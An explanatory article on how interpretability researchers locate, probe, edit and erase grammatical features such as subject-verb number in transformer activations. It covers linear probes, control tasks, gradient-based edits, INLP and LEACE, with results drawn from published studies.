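# Locating and editing grammatical features in the activations of transformer language models

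## What it means to locate and edit a grammatical feature

Given the beginning of a sentence, a language model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It computes these probabilities using long lists of numbers called activations. If a model writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one, its activations must carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural from the noun to the verb. Locating a grammatical feature like this one means finding where the activations encode it and in what form. Editing the feature means changing those activations while the model runs, so that it writes "are" where it would have written "is", without changing the input text or the trained weights.

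Linguists use this work to learn whether a system trained only to predict words has picked up grammatical rules or a set of shortcuts. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, use grammar to test their methods because any competent speaker knows which verb form goes with which subject. For many other questions about a model's activations, nobody knows the right answer in advance.

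### The grammar in one example

Take two sentence openings and the verb that should follow each:

- The author near the senators **is**
- The authors near the senators **are**

"Author" is singular and "authors" is plural. This property is called number, and it has two values in English. The verb has to match the number of its subject's main noun, however far back that noun is. Such matching between words is called agreement. In the example, "senators" is a distractor, a plural noun right before the verb that should not affect the verb's form.

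Other grammatical features also take one of a few values and affect the form of words. Tense places an event in time ("is" versus "was"). Aspect concerns how the event unfolds, as under way ("the author is writing") or completed ("the author has written"). Gender sorts nouns and pronouns into classes. English now marks it mostly on pronouns ("the author praised herself"), while French adjectives must agree with it too. Case marks a word's role in its sentence, such as "she" for a subject and "her" for an object, and most nouns in Russian or Finnish change their endings to show it. Researchers have studied English number far more than the rest, partly because it is easy to check.

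The two openings form a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the grammatical feature under study. They come from *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark for methods that find and edit such features. Both are correct English. Older test sets paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one ("the author near the senators are"), which is enough to check whether a model prefers the right form. Studying how a change in the input changes the output requires two correct sentences with different continuations.

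Preference tests did establish that there is something to look for. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes a 2016 experiment in which a recurrent network, an older type of model, was trained only to predict words and did much worse than chance when four distractors stood between subject and verb. Within three years, BERT, an early transformer, was close to perfect on the same task.

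### What the model computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies an ordinary medium-sized model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

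Each layer does two things. Attention moves information between positions: for each token it computes a weighted mix of what stands at that token and the ones before it, and so it can carry the number of "author" forward to "senators". A small feed-forward network, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Both steps add their result to the vector that was there already. This running vector is the residual stream, a way of looking at the transformer that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. For one token at layer ℓ, the update is

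h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

After the last layer the model rescales the vector and takes its dot product with a stored vector u for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, its logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) also sets out:

p(word) = exp(u(word) · h) / the sum of the same expression over all words.

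For the next word, this formula uses only the vector h at the last position. In the example, that is the vector at "senators", the only token with access to the whole opening. Much of the older work uses BERT, which attends in both directions and fills in a blank, so the relevant vector is the one at the blank where the verb should go.

### An address with three parts

Someone who wants to change the word "author" from singular to plural inside the model must decide which vector entries to change. With 32 layers and five tokens, there are 160 vectors to choose from, each with 4,096 entries.

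Locating a feature requires specifying both a layer and a token position, because the information moves between tokens. Arora and colleagues describe the residual stream as a bottleneck, since whatever in the input affects the output must be present at some token in every layer, though not necessarily the same one. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) tracked number through BERT's 12 layers by erasing it at one place at a time and checking whether the model still chose the right verb. Erasing it at the noun reduced accuracy only up to the eighth layer, while erasing it at the blank where the verb belonged reduced accuracy only after the ninth. Much of the information travelled through other words. Accuracy fell by about 10% when they stopped the blank from attending to the noun, and by as much as 40% when they stopped every token from doing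 so.

A layer and a position identify one vector, which holds a lot of information. The vector at "senators" has to encode that this word is plural and, before the model can produce "is", that the subject is singular. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) found both kinds of information in BERT. Small classifiers recovered the subject's number from the final-layer vector at the blank 99.4% of the time, and the distractor's number 88.4% of the time. Replacing the whole vector with another would alter both.

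The third part is therefore a direction in the 4,096-dimensional space of activations. How far an activation extends along this direction (their dot product) gives the value of the feature, with singular towards one end, for example, and plural towards the other. An edit can then change that value without changing anything at right angles to the direction. The direction need not line up with a single neuron (one coordinate of the vector), and a feature may need several directions, which together span a subspace.

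A direction found at one position may not work at another. Lasri and colleagues took the directions that encode number in BERT's verb activations and removed them from the noun activations. This did not harm the model's choice of verb, and neither did removing the noun directions from the verb activations. A description of a model's "number direction" is therefore incomplete without the position where it applies.

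### The linear representation hypothesis

Treating a grammatical feature as a direction assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions, or more generally as linear subspaces, in their activations. The idea owes much to word vectors, the predecessors of today's models, in which the offset from "walk" to "walked" was roughly parallel to the offset from "swim" to "swam". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 16 papers using the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. A large share of these papers use the hypothesis to justify linear methods without testing it.

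"Linear" can mean at least three things, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, pulled apart. Applied to number, they come out as follows:

- Subspace: the differences "authors" minus "author" and "senators" minus "senator" all point the same way.
- Measurement: a weighted sum of the entries of an activation gives the log-odds that the coming verb is plural.
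- Intervention: adding a fixed vector to the activation makes a plural verb more likely and leaves other properties, such as tense, where they were.

Park and colleagues proved that the three fit together if one measures angles and lengths in a suitable way. The proof covers only the last layer, but Lee and colleagues point out that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure and the most effective edits in the middle layers.

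*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives another reason, in mathematical terms, to keep measurement and intervention apart. If we stretch one axis of the activation space by a factor of two and adjust the surrounding weights so that the model computes exactly what it did before, a vector added to activations must be twice as long along that axis to have the same effect, while a vector of weights for reading activations must be half as long. Both are stored as lists of 4,096 numbers, but they are different kinds of object, and a good vector for reading a feature may be a poor one for changing it.

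The hypothesis also has stronger and weaker forms. The strong form, that every feature has a linear direction, is false, because some language models place the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak form, that some features are linear, is too weak to refute. For verbal number, *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) uses a demanding version in which a linear subspace contains all the information about the feature, so that deleting the subspace would delete the feature. Lee and colleagues propose that any such claim should specify the model, the place in it, the feature and the data. For example, an experiment could refute the claim that BERT carries the subject's number linearly at the blank in layer 10, on Wikipedia sentences.

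### Reading, use and side effects

Researchers need separate evidence to show that grammatical number can be read from an activation, that the model uses it there, and that they can change it there without disturbing anything else.

Readability is the easiest to establish. One trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature from activations, and tests it on new sentences. High accuracy shows that the information is available, but not that anything later in the network depends on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes that the probe may have learned something correlated with the target, as word frequency is with part of speech, or may be flexible enough to find patterns in noise.

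In experiments on BERT by Lasri and colleagues, probes read number from nouns almost perfectly in every layer, but erasing it from the nouns after the eighth layer made no difference to the verb BERT predicted. In those later layers, the noun's number is readable but not used for this task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The experiment broke a truthfulness probe down into dictionary features, which are directions from a large learned list, and deleted some of them. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

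To show that a model uses a feature, one has to change the activation and see whether the output changes as predicted. If it does, that is strong evidence of use, but a negative result is weaker evidence than it looks because attention in later layers can bring the same information back in from another token. This is probably why erasing grammatical number at BERT's masked position in the early layers did no harm.

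Freedom from side effects is the hardest to show, because an edit might disturb any number of things. Canby and colleagues checked one of them. They edited the subject's number at the blank, then used separately trained probes to measure completeness, which is how fully the subject now read as having the other number, and selectivity, which is how far the distractor still read as it had before. Both run from 0 to 1. The best of six methods in BERT's final layer scored 1.00 on completeness and 0.72 on selectivity, so even a fully successful edit of "author" also affected the reading of "senators". These scores share the weakness of all probe readings, although edits that scored better overall generally also changed more of BERT's verbs.

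Some leakage is to be expected. Models represent more features than they have dimensions, a condition known as superposition, so the features' directions overlap. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) adds that a direction estimated from a limited set of examples also picks up whatever else varied with the target. If the plural subjects in the examples are mostly groups of people and the singular ones mostly objects, the "number" direction will partly encode whether the subject is a person. An edit with no leakage would require directions at right angles to each other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that they rarely are, but that a partial fit is often enough for steering.

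### With and without a trained classifier

Some methods for finding a direction train a classifier, called a probe, on labelled activations. The trained probe's weights then serve as the direction or as the starting point for an edit.

Methods that don't use probes still need some supervision to locate a feature. The simplest averages the activations of singular sentences and of plural ones, then subtracts one average from the other. This requires no training, but someone must first sort the sentences by number. Swapping activations between two sentences requires a minimal pair, and so does distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by training it to change the model's next word as intended. Principal component analysis needs no labels to find the direction along which activations vary most, but what varies most may not be number, so a researcher still needs known examples to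 check.

Canby and colleagues note that a probe can learn from ordinary labelled sentences, whereas methods based on swapping need matched pairs, which usually have to come from templates. However, a probe is itself a trained classifier, and working without one helps researchers avoid crediting the model with something that only the classifier learned. Millière adds that reading a model's representations without a classifier is still only correlational. Researchers have to intervene on the representations to test whether the model uses what they found.

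### Scoring an edit

Interventions need a common measure of effect. Arora and colleagues use the log odds-ratio, which compares the odds between the two verb forms before and after the edit. Write p for the probabilities of the untouched model on "The author near the senators" and p′ for those of the same model, on the same words, with the edit in place:

score = ln [ p(is)/p(are) × p′(are)/p′(is) ].

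Suppose p(is) = 0.6 and p(are) = 0.1 before the edit, so the singular is 6 times as likely as the plural. After the edit, p′(is) = 0.1 and p′(are) = 0.5, so the plural is 5 times as likely as the singular. The score is ln(6 × 5) = ln 30, or about 3.4. An edit that has no effect scores 0, and one that makes "is" even more likely relative to "are" scores below 0.

The score is the sum of ln 6, about 1.8, which brings the two verbs from their original odds to a tie, and ln 5, about 1.6, which is how far the edit went past the tie. A score can therefore be positive even though the verb has not flipped. In this sentence, any score under 1.8 leaves "is" ahead, and a model that began with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.001 for the two verbs would need about 6.9 to reach a tie.

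In the ratio p(are)/p(is), the sum over all words in the formula for next-word probabilities cancels, so ln(p(are)/p(is)) equals (u(are) − u(is)) · h. The log odds-ratio is the change in this quantity, so it measures how far the edit has moved the final vector h in the direction u(are) − u(is).

The score depends only on how the edit changes the ratio of p(are) to p(is). In the worked example, all other words together held 0.3 of the probability before the edit and 0.4 after it, but the score would be the same for any other totals if the two ratios stayed the same. An edit that left p′(are) = 0.005 and p′(is) = 0.001 would also score 3.4, even though the model would then assign 99.4% of the probability to other words.

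## Training a classifier to find a feature

The simplest kind of probe is the linear probe, which separates singular activations from plural ones with a flat boundary.

### Building a linear probe

To find a direction for the subject's number, a researcher goes through four steps:

1. Pick a layer and a token position, run a few thousand sentences through the model and save the activation h at that place for each sentence.
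2. Label each activation y = 1 if the subject is plural and y = 0 if it is singular.
3. Fit a weight vector w and an offset b by logistic regression. The probe's probability that the subject is plural is p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
4. Check the predictions on sentences that played no part in the fitting.

Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise

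−(1/N) Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ] + α‖w‖².

The first part is large when the probe gives the wrong value a high probability. The second part penalises large weights, because with 4,096 weights and a few thousand sentences the probe could otherwise fit chance patterns in the sample. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, fitted their probes with this formula and chose α for each layer by trying eight values on held-out sentences.

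The boundary lies where w · h + b = 0. The weight vector w is perpendicular to it and points toward the plural side, so w is the candidate for the model's number direction. Many researchers, including Wang and colleagues, first rescale every entry of the activation to the same spread. They would then have to divide each weight by the original spread of its entry to get a direction they could add to the original activations.

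### Layer, position and pooling

The choice of layer matters little when probing for a word's own inflection. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that linear probes on recent models classify the inflection of English words with an accuracy of 0.9 to 1.0 at every layer, while the word's identity becomes harder to predict in deeper layers.

The word at which a probe is trained matters more when the network has to carry information across several words. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. They used sentences with five words between subject and verb, trained a separate probe for grammatical number at each word, and tested each probe at all the other words. In sentences where the network went on to prefer the right verb, the probe trained at the subject worked poorly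 elsewhere, but the probes trained at the words in between worked on one another's activations. The network apparently encodes number one way when it reads the noun and another way between the noun and the verb. Lasri and colleagues later found a similar difference between noun and verb positions in BERT.

A property of a whole sentence has no obvious position, so researchers either take the activation at the last token, usually a full stop, or average the activations of several tokens. In models that process text from left to right, an average includes tokens that came too early to carry the information, which can weaken the signal.

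### Accuracy and memorisation

A model may fail to use information that a probe can read from its activations, even where that information would help. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) describes a network trained to restore missing suffixes in Basque, a language whose nouns take many case endings. Probes could largely recover the information needed for the right suffix even where the network predicted the wrong one. However, the probes were neural networks with two hidden layers, so they may have computed some of that information rather than reading it from the network.

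Control tasks estimate how much a probe can learn by memorising words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a model from just before BERT, for part of speech (noun, verb and so on, with 45 tags). For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. Nothing about English predicts these tags, so a probe can only learn them by memorising words. They trained the same kind of probe on both tasks and subtracted its accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on part of speech. They called the difference selectivity, which is unrelated to the selectivity of an edit.

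| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the meaningless one. It was also more likely than the linear probe to mislabel singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect it combined separate cues for "plural" and "name" into a distinction that ELMo did not encode.

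The control also changed the comparison of layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between this accuracy and accuracy on the control task was larger on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher only because words are easier to recognise there.

Memorisation is a particular problem when probing for number, because the form of an English noun nearly always shows whether it is singular or plural. A probe can score well at the noun by memorising that words such as "authors" are plural, without finding a general direction for number. Testing on nouns absent from the training set helps, as does predicting the subject's number from the activations at a later word. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, inflection probes beat their controls by 0.4 to 0.6 across models and languages, so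 memorisation cannot explain all of their accuracy, although rare words and categories caused most of the errors.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving each word a single tag, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb. It argues that this makes the task unlike language and rewards pure memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on random tags and so appeared to be the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The method assumes that success on the control comes from the probe alone, but the comparison of ELMo's layers suggests that it also depends on the activations, since a probe can only memorise words it can recognise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits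 needed to transmit the labels, given the activations, and needs no such tuning of the probe.

The control also has to test for the specific shortcut a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the labels depended partly on an activation's position in the text, so a probe could use position to help predict them. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

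### Why the best boundary can be the wrong direction

A linear probe can fully separate the classes only if a flat boundary exists between them. Even then, the direction that best separates them may differ from the direction in which the model encodes the feature.

Suppose the first entry of an activation is s + n and the second is n, where s is +1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, and n reflects how common the noun is. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives s exactly, so the best probe has weights (1, −1). But replacing a singular noun with an equally common plural one changes only the first entry. Adding (1, −1) to a singular noun's activation raises s from −1 to +1 but also lowers n by 1, so later layers receive the activation of a plural but less common noun.

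This probe put weight on an entry with no information about grammatical number because doing so cancelled noise. That weight improves classification but causes side effects when the probe is used to edit activations.

### Editing with a probe's gradient

Training a probe adjusts its weights to fit the activations. To edit, one holds the weights fixed and adjusts the activation until the probe's answer changes. For a logistic probe, one step of gradient descent towards a desired value y* is

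h′ = h + η (y* − p) w,

where η sets the size of the step. If the probe gives a plural subject a probability of 0.2 and we want a plural, then with η = 0.5 we add 0.4w. The edit therefore runs along the probe's weight vector. With a nonlinear probe, the direction depends on the activation.

Giulianelli and colleagues used such steps on their LSTM. In sentences where the network preferred the wrong verb, number was already harder to decode from the activations at the subject, before any distractor appeared. They therefore moved the activations one step towards the correct number right after the subject, with η = 0.5, and let the network process the rest of the sentence. In "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network had slightly preferred "suggest" (log-probability −5.70) to "suggests" (−5.75). After the edit, it preferred "suggests" (−5.69) to "suggest" (−6.44). The scores of the other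 words barely changed.

The edit raised accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions with the same grammar. There were only 41 ordinary sentences, so the first gain amounts to three more correct answers. The gain on the 369 nonsense sentences, about 18 more correct answers, is better evidence. The edit can't be used to improve a model on new text because it requires knowing the correct grammatical number in advance, but it indicates that the network uses the information the probes detect.

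In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) applied the idea to sentence structure in BERT. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", "was" fits if only the dog is falling, and "were" fits if the boy and the dog are the subject together. Linguists draw the two readings as different trees. One type of probe predicted the distance between each pair of words in the tree, and another predicted each word's depth in the tree. The researchers used gradient descent to adjust the activations at one layer, bringing the probe's output as close as they could to the tree for one reading, and then ran the remaining layers.

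Using a three-layer distance probe to edit activations towards the "were" reading made plural verbs more likely, and the effect was significant in layers 6 to 14 and some others. Depth probes had also recovered sentence structure well, but edits made with them had no consistent effect on BERT's choice of word. The result was similar for a BERT trained further to answer questions. For "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", the probe recovered the intended tree from the edited activations, but the model's answer about who had the telescope hardly depended on which tree the edit targeted.

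Either the question-answering model did not use sentence structure, or it read the structure from somewhere the probe did not. The latter is possible whenever a model stores the same information twice. For example, if two entries of an activation are both +1 for plural and −1 for singular, a probe with weights (0, 1) is always correct. But if later layers read only the first entry, reversing the sign of the second will flip the probe's answer without changing the verb the model produces.

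Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found such duplication in a smaller BERT. They estimated that the two halves of its activations carried 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a unit of information) about a word's depth in the tree, while the whole activation carried only 2.7. They then trained probes with dropout, which sets a random share of the entries to zero in each round of training, so that a probe cannot rely on one copy. Edits with these probes shifted the answers of a question-answering BERT, and depth probes now changed the choice of verb as well. The probes therefore probably caused the negative result of 2021. Edits still never shifted models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another by more than 1%.

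Dropout made the probes less accurate at predicting the trees but made the edits more effective. Hewitt and Liang had found that dropout did little for nonlinear probes on control tasks, so neither accuracy nor a control task would have identified the probes that worked best for editing. Another way to handle duplication is to train one probe after another, removing the direction each one finds. Some methods for erasing a feature are based on this procedure.

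Gradient edits still give uneven results in newer models. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, tested two versions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One takes a single step that moves every entry up or down by the same amount, and the other takes several steps within a size limit. They scored edits with Canby and colleagues' reliability measure, the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. An edit that does nothing therefore scores near 0, even though it is perfectly selective.

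For agreement across a distractor phrase, the single step scored 0.91 and the several steps scored 0.36. In Pythia-70M, a far smaller model, the single step scored 0.66 and the several steps scored 0.92. On natural Wikipedia sentences, neither scored above 0.5 in Llama. These scores are again probe readings, not counts of changed verbs. Khorasani and colleagues attribute the uneven results to the quality of the probe behind each edit. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) points out that researchers can also adjust the size of the edit to trade completeness against selectivity, which most other methods do not allow.

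### Probes for grammaticality

Two studies from 2026 train probes for whether a whole sentence is grammatical. This property is separate from number, since "The author is here" and "The authors are here" differ in number but are both grammatical. Pushing an activation towards "grammatical" would not determine whether the model writes "is" or "are", and neither study tried such edits.

A sentence has correct agreement when its subject and verb are both singular or both plural. If an activation held only the subject's number and the verb's number, each along its own direction, the four combinations would form the corners of a rectangle, with the grammatical ones diagonally opposite. No flat boundary can separate those two corners from the other two, so a linear probe can succeed only if the model has already compared the two numbers and stored the result.

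Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal and old books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. A language model classified about 94% of a sample of the damaged sentences as ungrammatical. The researchers trained probes on the activations at the last token in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and probes on the middle layers generally worked best.

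The researchers then tested the probes on sentences written or collected by linguists. BLiMP consists of pairs, one sentence grammatical and the other not, while CoLA and SyntaxGym label sentences singly. The comparison was the model's own probability for the sentence, averaged over its tokens on a log scale. The results for Gemma-2-9B include four languages on which the probe had no training:

| Test | Measure | Sentence probability | Probe |
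|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | pairs ranked correctly | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| BLiMP | AUC | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| CoLA | AUC | 0.62–0.65 | 0.79–0.81 |
| SyntaxGym | AUC | 0.49–0.54 | 0.67–0.71 |
| Swedish | AUC | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Russian | AUC | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Chinese | AUC | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Dutch | pairs ranked correctly | 0.86 | 0.84 |

AUC is the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores above a random ungrammatical one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probability is much better at separating paired sentences, which share most of their words, than unrelated ones. Across unrelated sentences, a rare word or odd topic can lower the probability more than a grammatical error does.

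Whether the probe did better than probability depended on the kind of error. On subject–verb agreement, it ranked 95% of BLiMP's pairs correctly, compared with 83% for probability, though its training data contained no errors made specifically to break agreement. On ellipsis, where a sentence leaves words out, it did worse than probability (74% compared with 82%). It was also worse at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which suggests that it measures something closer to grammar than to general oddness.

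Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used a simpler probe on 25 models. They subtracted the average activation of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones and classified new sentences by the dot product of their activations with this difference. The training sentences came from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook. They counted a probe as successful on one of BLiMP's 67 sets if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. The share of sets with a successful probe ranged from 13% in the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, to 94% in the largest, with 14 billion. On sentence pairs, the probe was up to 13 points less accurate than sentence probability in small models and up to 7 points more accurate in large ones. Li and Kim always used the last layer, which may partly explain why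 their accuracies are lower than those of Wang and colleagues.

They also tested probes at different positions in the sentence. As expected, the probes found no signal just before the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical, but they found one in every model at that word and at the final punctuation mark. Probes succeeded on more sets at the punctuation mark, though successful probes were more accurate at the ungrammatical word than at the punctuation mark. Most probes also worked on kinds of error they had not been trained on.

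Grammatical sentences are usually more probable, so a probe might be detecting probability rather than grammaticality. To check, Li and Kim trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. When probes trained on English were tested on five other languages, they lost little accuracy in two Llama models but much more in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

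## Erasing a feature from the activations

Erasing a grammatical feature from a model's activations tests whether the model uses that feature. If BERT relies on the subject's number in its activations to choose between "is" and "are", then erasing that information should leave it unable to choose correctly.

Lasri and colleagues set two conditions for such a test. A probe must be able to read the feature from the activations, because a model cannot use information that isn't there. The model must also do well on a task that requires the feature, such as agreement. Hao and Linzen (2023) point out in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* that erasing number should lower accuracy to about 50% when the only options are "is" and "are". A fall to near zero would mean that the edit had reversed the number instead of erasing it.

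### Iterative nullspace projection

A probe's weight vector w can serve for erasing as well as for pushing an activation towards another value. To erase, one removes the activation's component along w:

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w.

Now w · h′ = 0 for every activation, so the probe gives the same answer whatever the sentence. The vectors with w · h = 0 form the null space of w, which gives iterative nullspace projection (INLP) its name. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the method, which goes as follows:

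1. Train a linear probe for number on the activations.
2. Remove the component along the probe's weight vector from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on the resulting activations and remove its direction too.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the more common value.

One round is rarely enough to erase a feature. Suppose the first entry of an activation averages +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, with some random variation, and the second entry is half the first plus independent noise. The class means then differ by (2, 1). Since the second entry is only a noisier copy of the first, the best probe ignores it and has w = (1, 0). Removing this direction sets the first entry to zero but leaves the second unchanged. The class means now differ by (0, 1), and a new probe can still read number from the copy, though less accurately. Another round would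 remove the copy too, but because this activation has only two entries, nothing would be left of it.

Real activations have hundreds of dimensions to spare. For a feature with two values, each round removes one dimension, at right angles to those already removed. Ravfogel and colleagues tried the method on GloVe, an older set of word vectors, using words that lie closer to "he" or to "she", which reflects association rather than grammatical gender. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds.

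### Erasing in one step

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) showed that a single step can erase a feature. Its method, least-squares concept erasure, relies on a theorem that all linear classifiers fail to beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean.

The main part of the proof starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score at the class mean. For a convex loss, such as the logistic loss used to fit probes, the average loss over a class is never lower than the loss at the average score. So if singular and plural activations have the same mean, the classifier can't do better than guessing the same score for every activation. Conversely, if the means differ, a classifier can lower its loss by putting some weight on the difference.

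An eraser therefore only has to make the means equal. It does not have to hunt down every direction that some probe might use. Many linear edits would achieve this, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in average squared distance:

h′ = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ).

Here μ is the mean of all activations. W whitens the activations, transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the directions in which the whitened class means differ, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula subtracts the part of the activation that correlates with the label.

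For a feature with two values, P keeps a single direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also notes. If the covariance matrix Σ of the activations has an inverse, the formula then simplifies to

h′ = h − [ w · (h − μ) / (w · d) ] d,

where d is the difference between the class means and w = Σ⁻¹d. The edit measures the feature along w, roughly as a good probe would, but subtracts along d. INLP uses one vector for both purposes.

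In the example, d = (2, 1), w is a multiple of (1, 0), and μ is zero if the classes are of equal size. The edit subtracts (2, 1) multiplied by half the first entry. This sets the first entry to zero and subtracts half of the first entry's old value from the second, so one step removes grammatical number and leaves only the noise in the second entry.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two classes can have the same mean but different distributions. Suppose one entry is 0 for every singular subject, while for plural subjects it is 1 three times out of four and −3 the rest of the time. Both means are 0, so a logistic probe learns nothing. Yet a random plural subject scores higher than a random singular one 75% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.75. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the general point that the theorem covers convex losses, and that a linear score can still rank examples usefully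 after erasure. A non-linear classifier does even better here by checking whether the entry is 0.

Linear erasure often leaves non-linear traces of a feature. After Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of INLP to word vectors, a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender from them with 85.0% accuracy. The later layers of a transformer are also non-linear and could in principle do the same. Agreement can therefore survive an erasure even if attention doesn't restore the feature from other words.

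A general method for non-linear erasure seems unlikely. Non-linear erasers exist, but one fitted against one family of classifiers tends to fail against others. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that removing every non-linear trace of a feature without damaging the rest of the activation requires detailed knowledge of how the data were generated.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT relies on to predict words. They removed a property from the final layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In their main experiment, the word was visible in the input, so BERT's accuracy was 94% before the removal.

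Deleting any part of an activation might reduce accuracy, so the experiment included two controls. One removes the same number of random directions instead. If accuracy falls as much, the original drop can't be attributed to the property. The other adds the correct value of the property back to the erased activations and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop.

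| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before (%) | Words correct after (%) | Words correct, random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (subject, object etc.) | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
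| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes correctly identified whether a word started a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's performance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was close to zero (p = 0.87). Six data points could reveal only a very strong relationship, so this does not show that the two are unrelated. Even so, phrase boundaries are another example of information that probes can read but BERT apparently does not use, at least in the final layer.

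The top row of the table is much less informative than it looks, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations at random hurt its performance almost as much as removing the dimensions that encode grammatical relations. The evidence is better for part of speech, where the gap between targeted and random removal was 44 points with 45 tags and 28 points with 12 tags.

In a version of the test that hid the word BERT had to predict, removing the 12 tags hurt accuracy more on determiners such as "the" than on nouns, as a linguist might expect. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT began to put content words where function words belong, such as "rotate" in place of "and".

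Belrose and colleagues later repeated the part-of-speech test one layer at a time, with 18 tags. INLP removed 360 dimensions but left the tags partly readable, and its effect on word prediction peaked at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, and its effect was small up to layer 8 and peaked at layer 11. A researcher with only the INLP results would probably have placed BERT's use of part of speech in the wrong layer.

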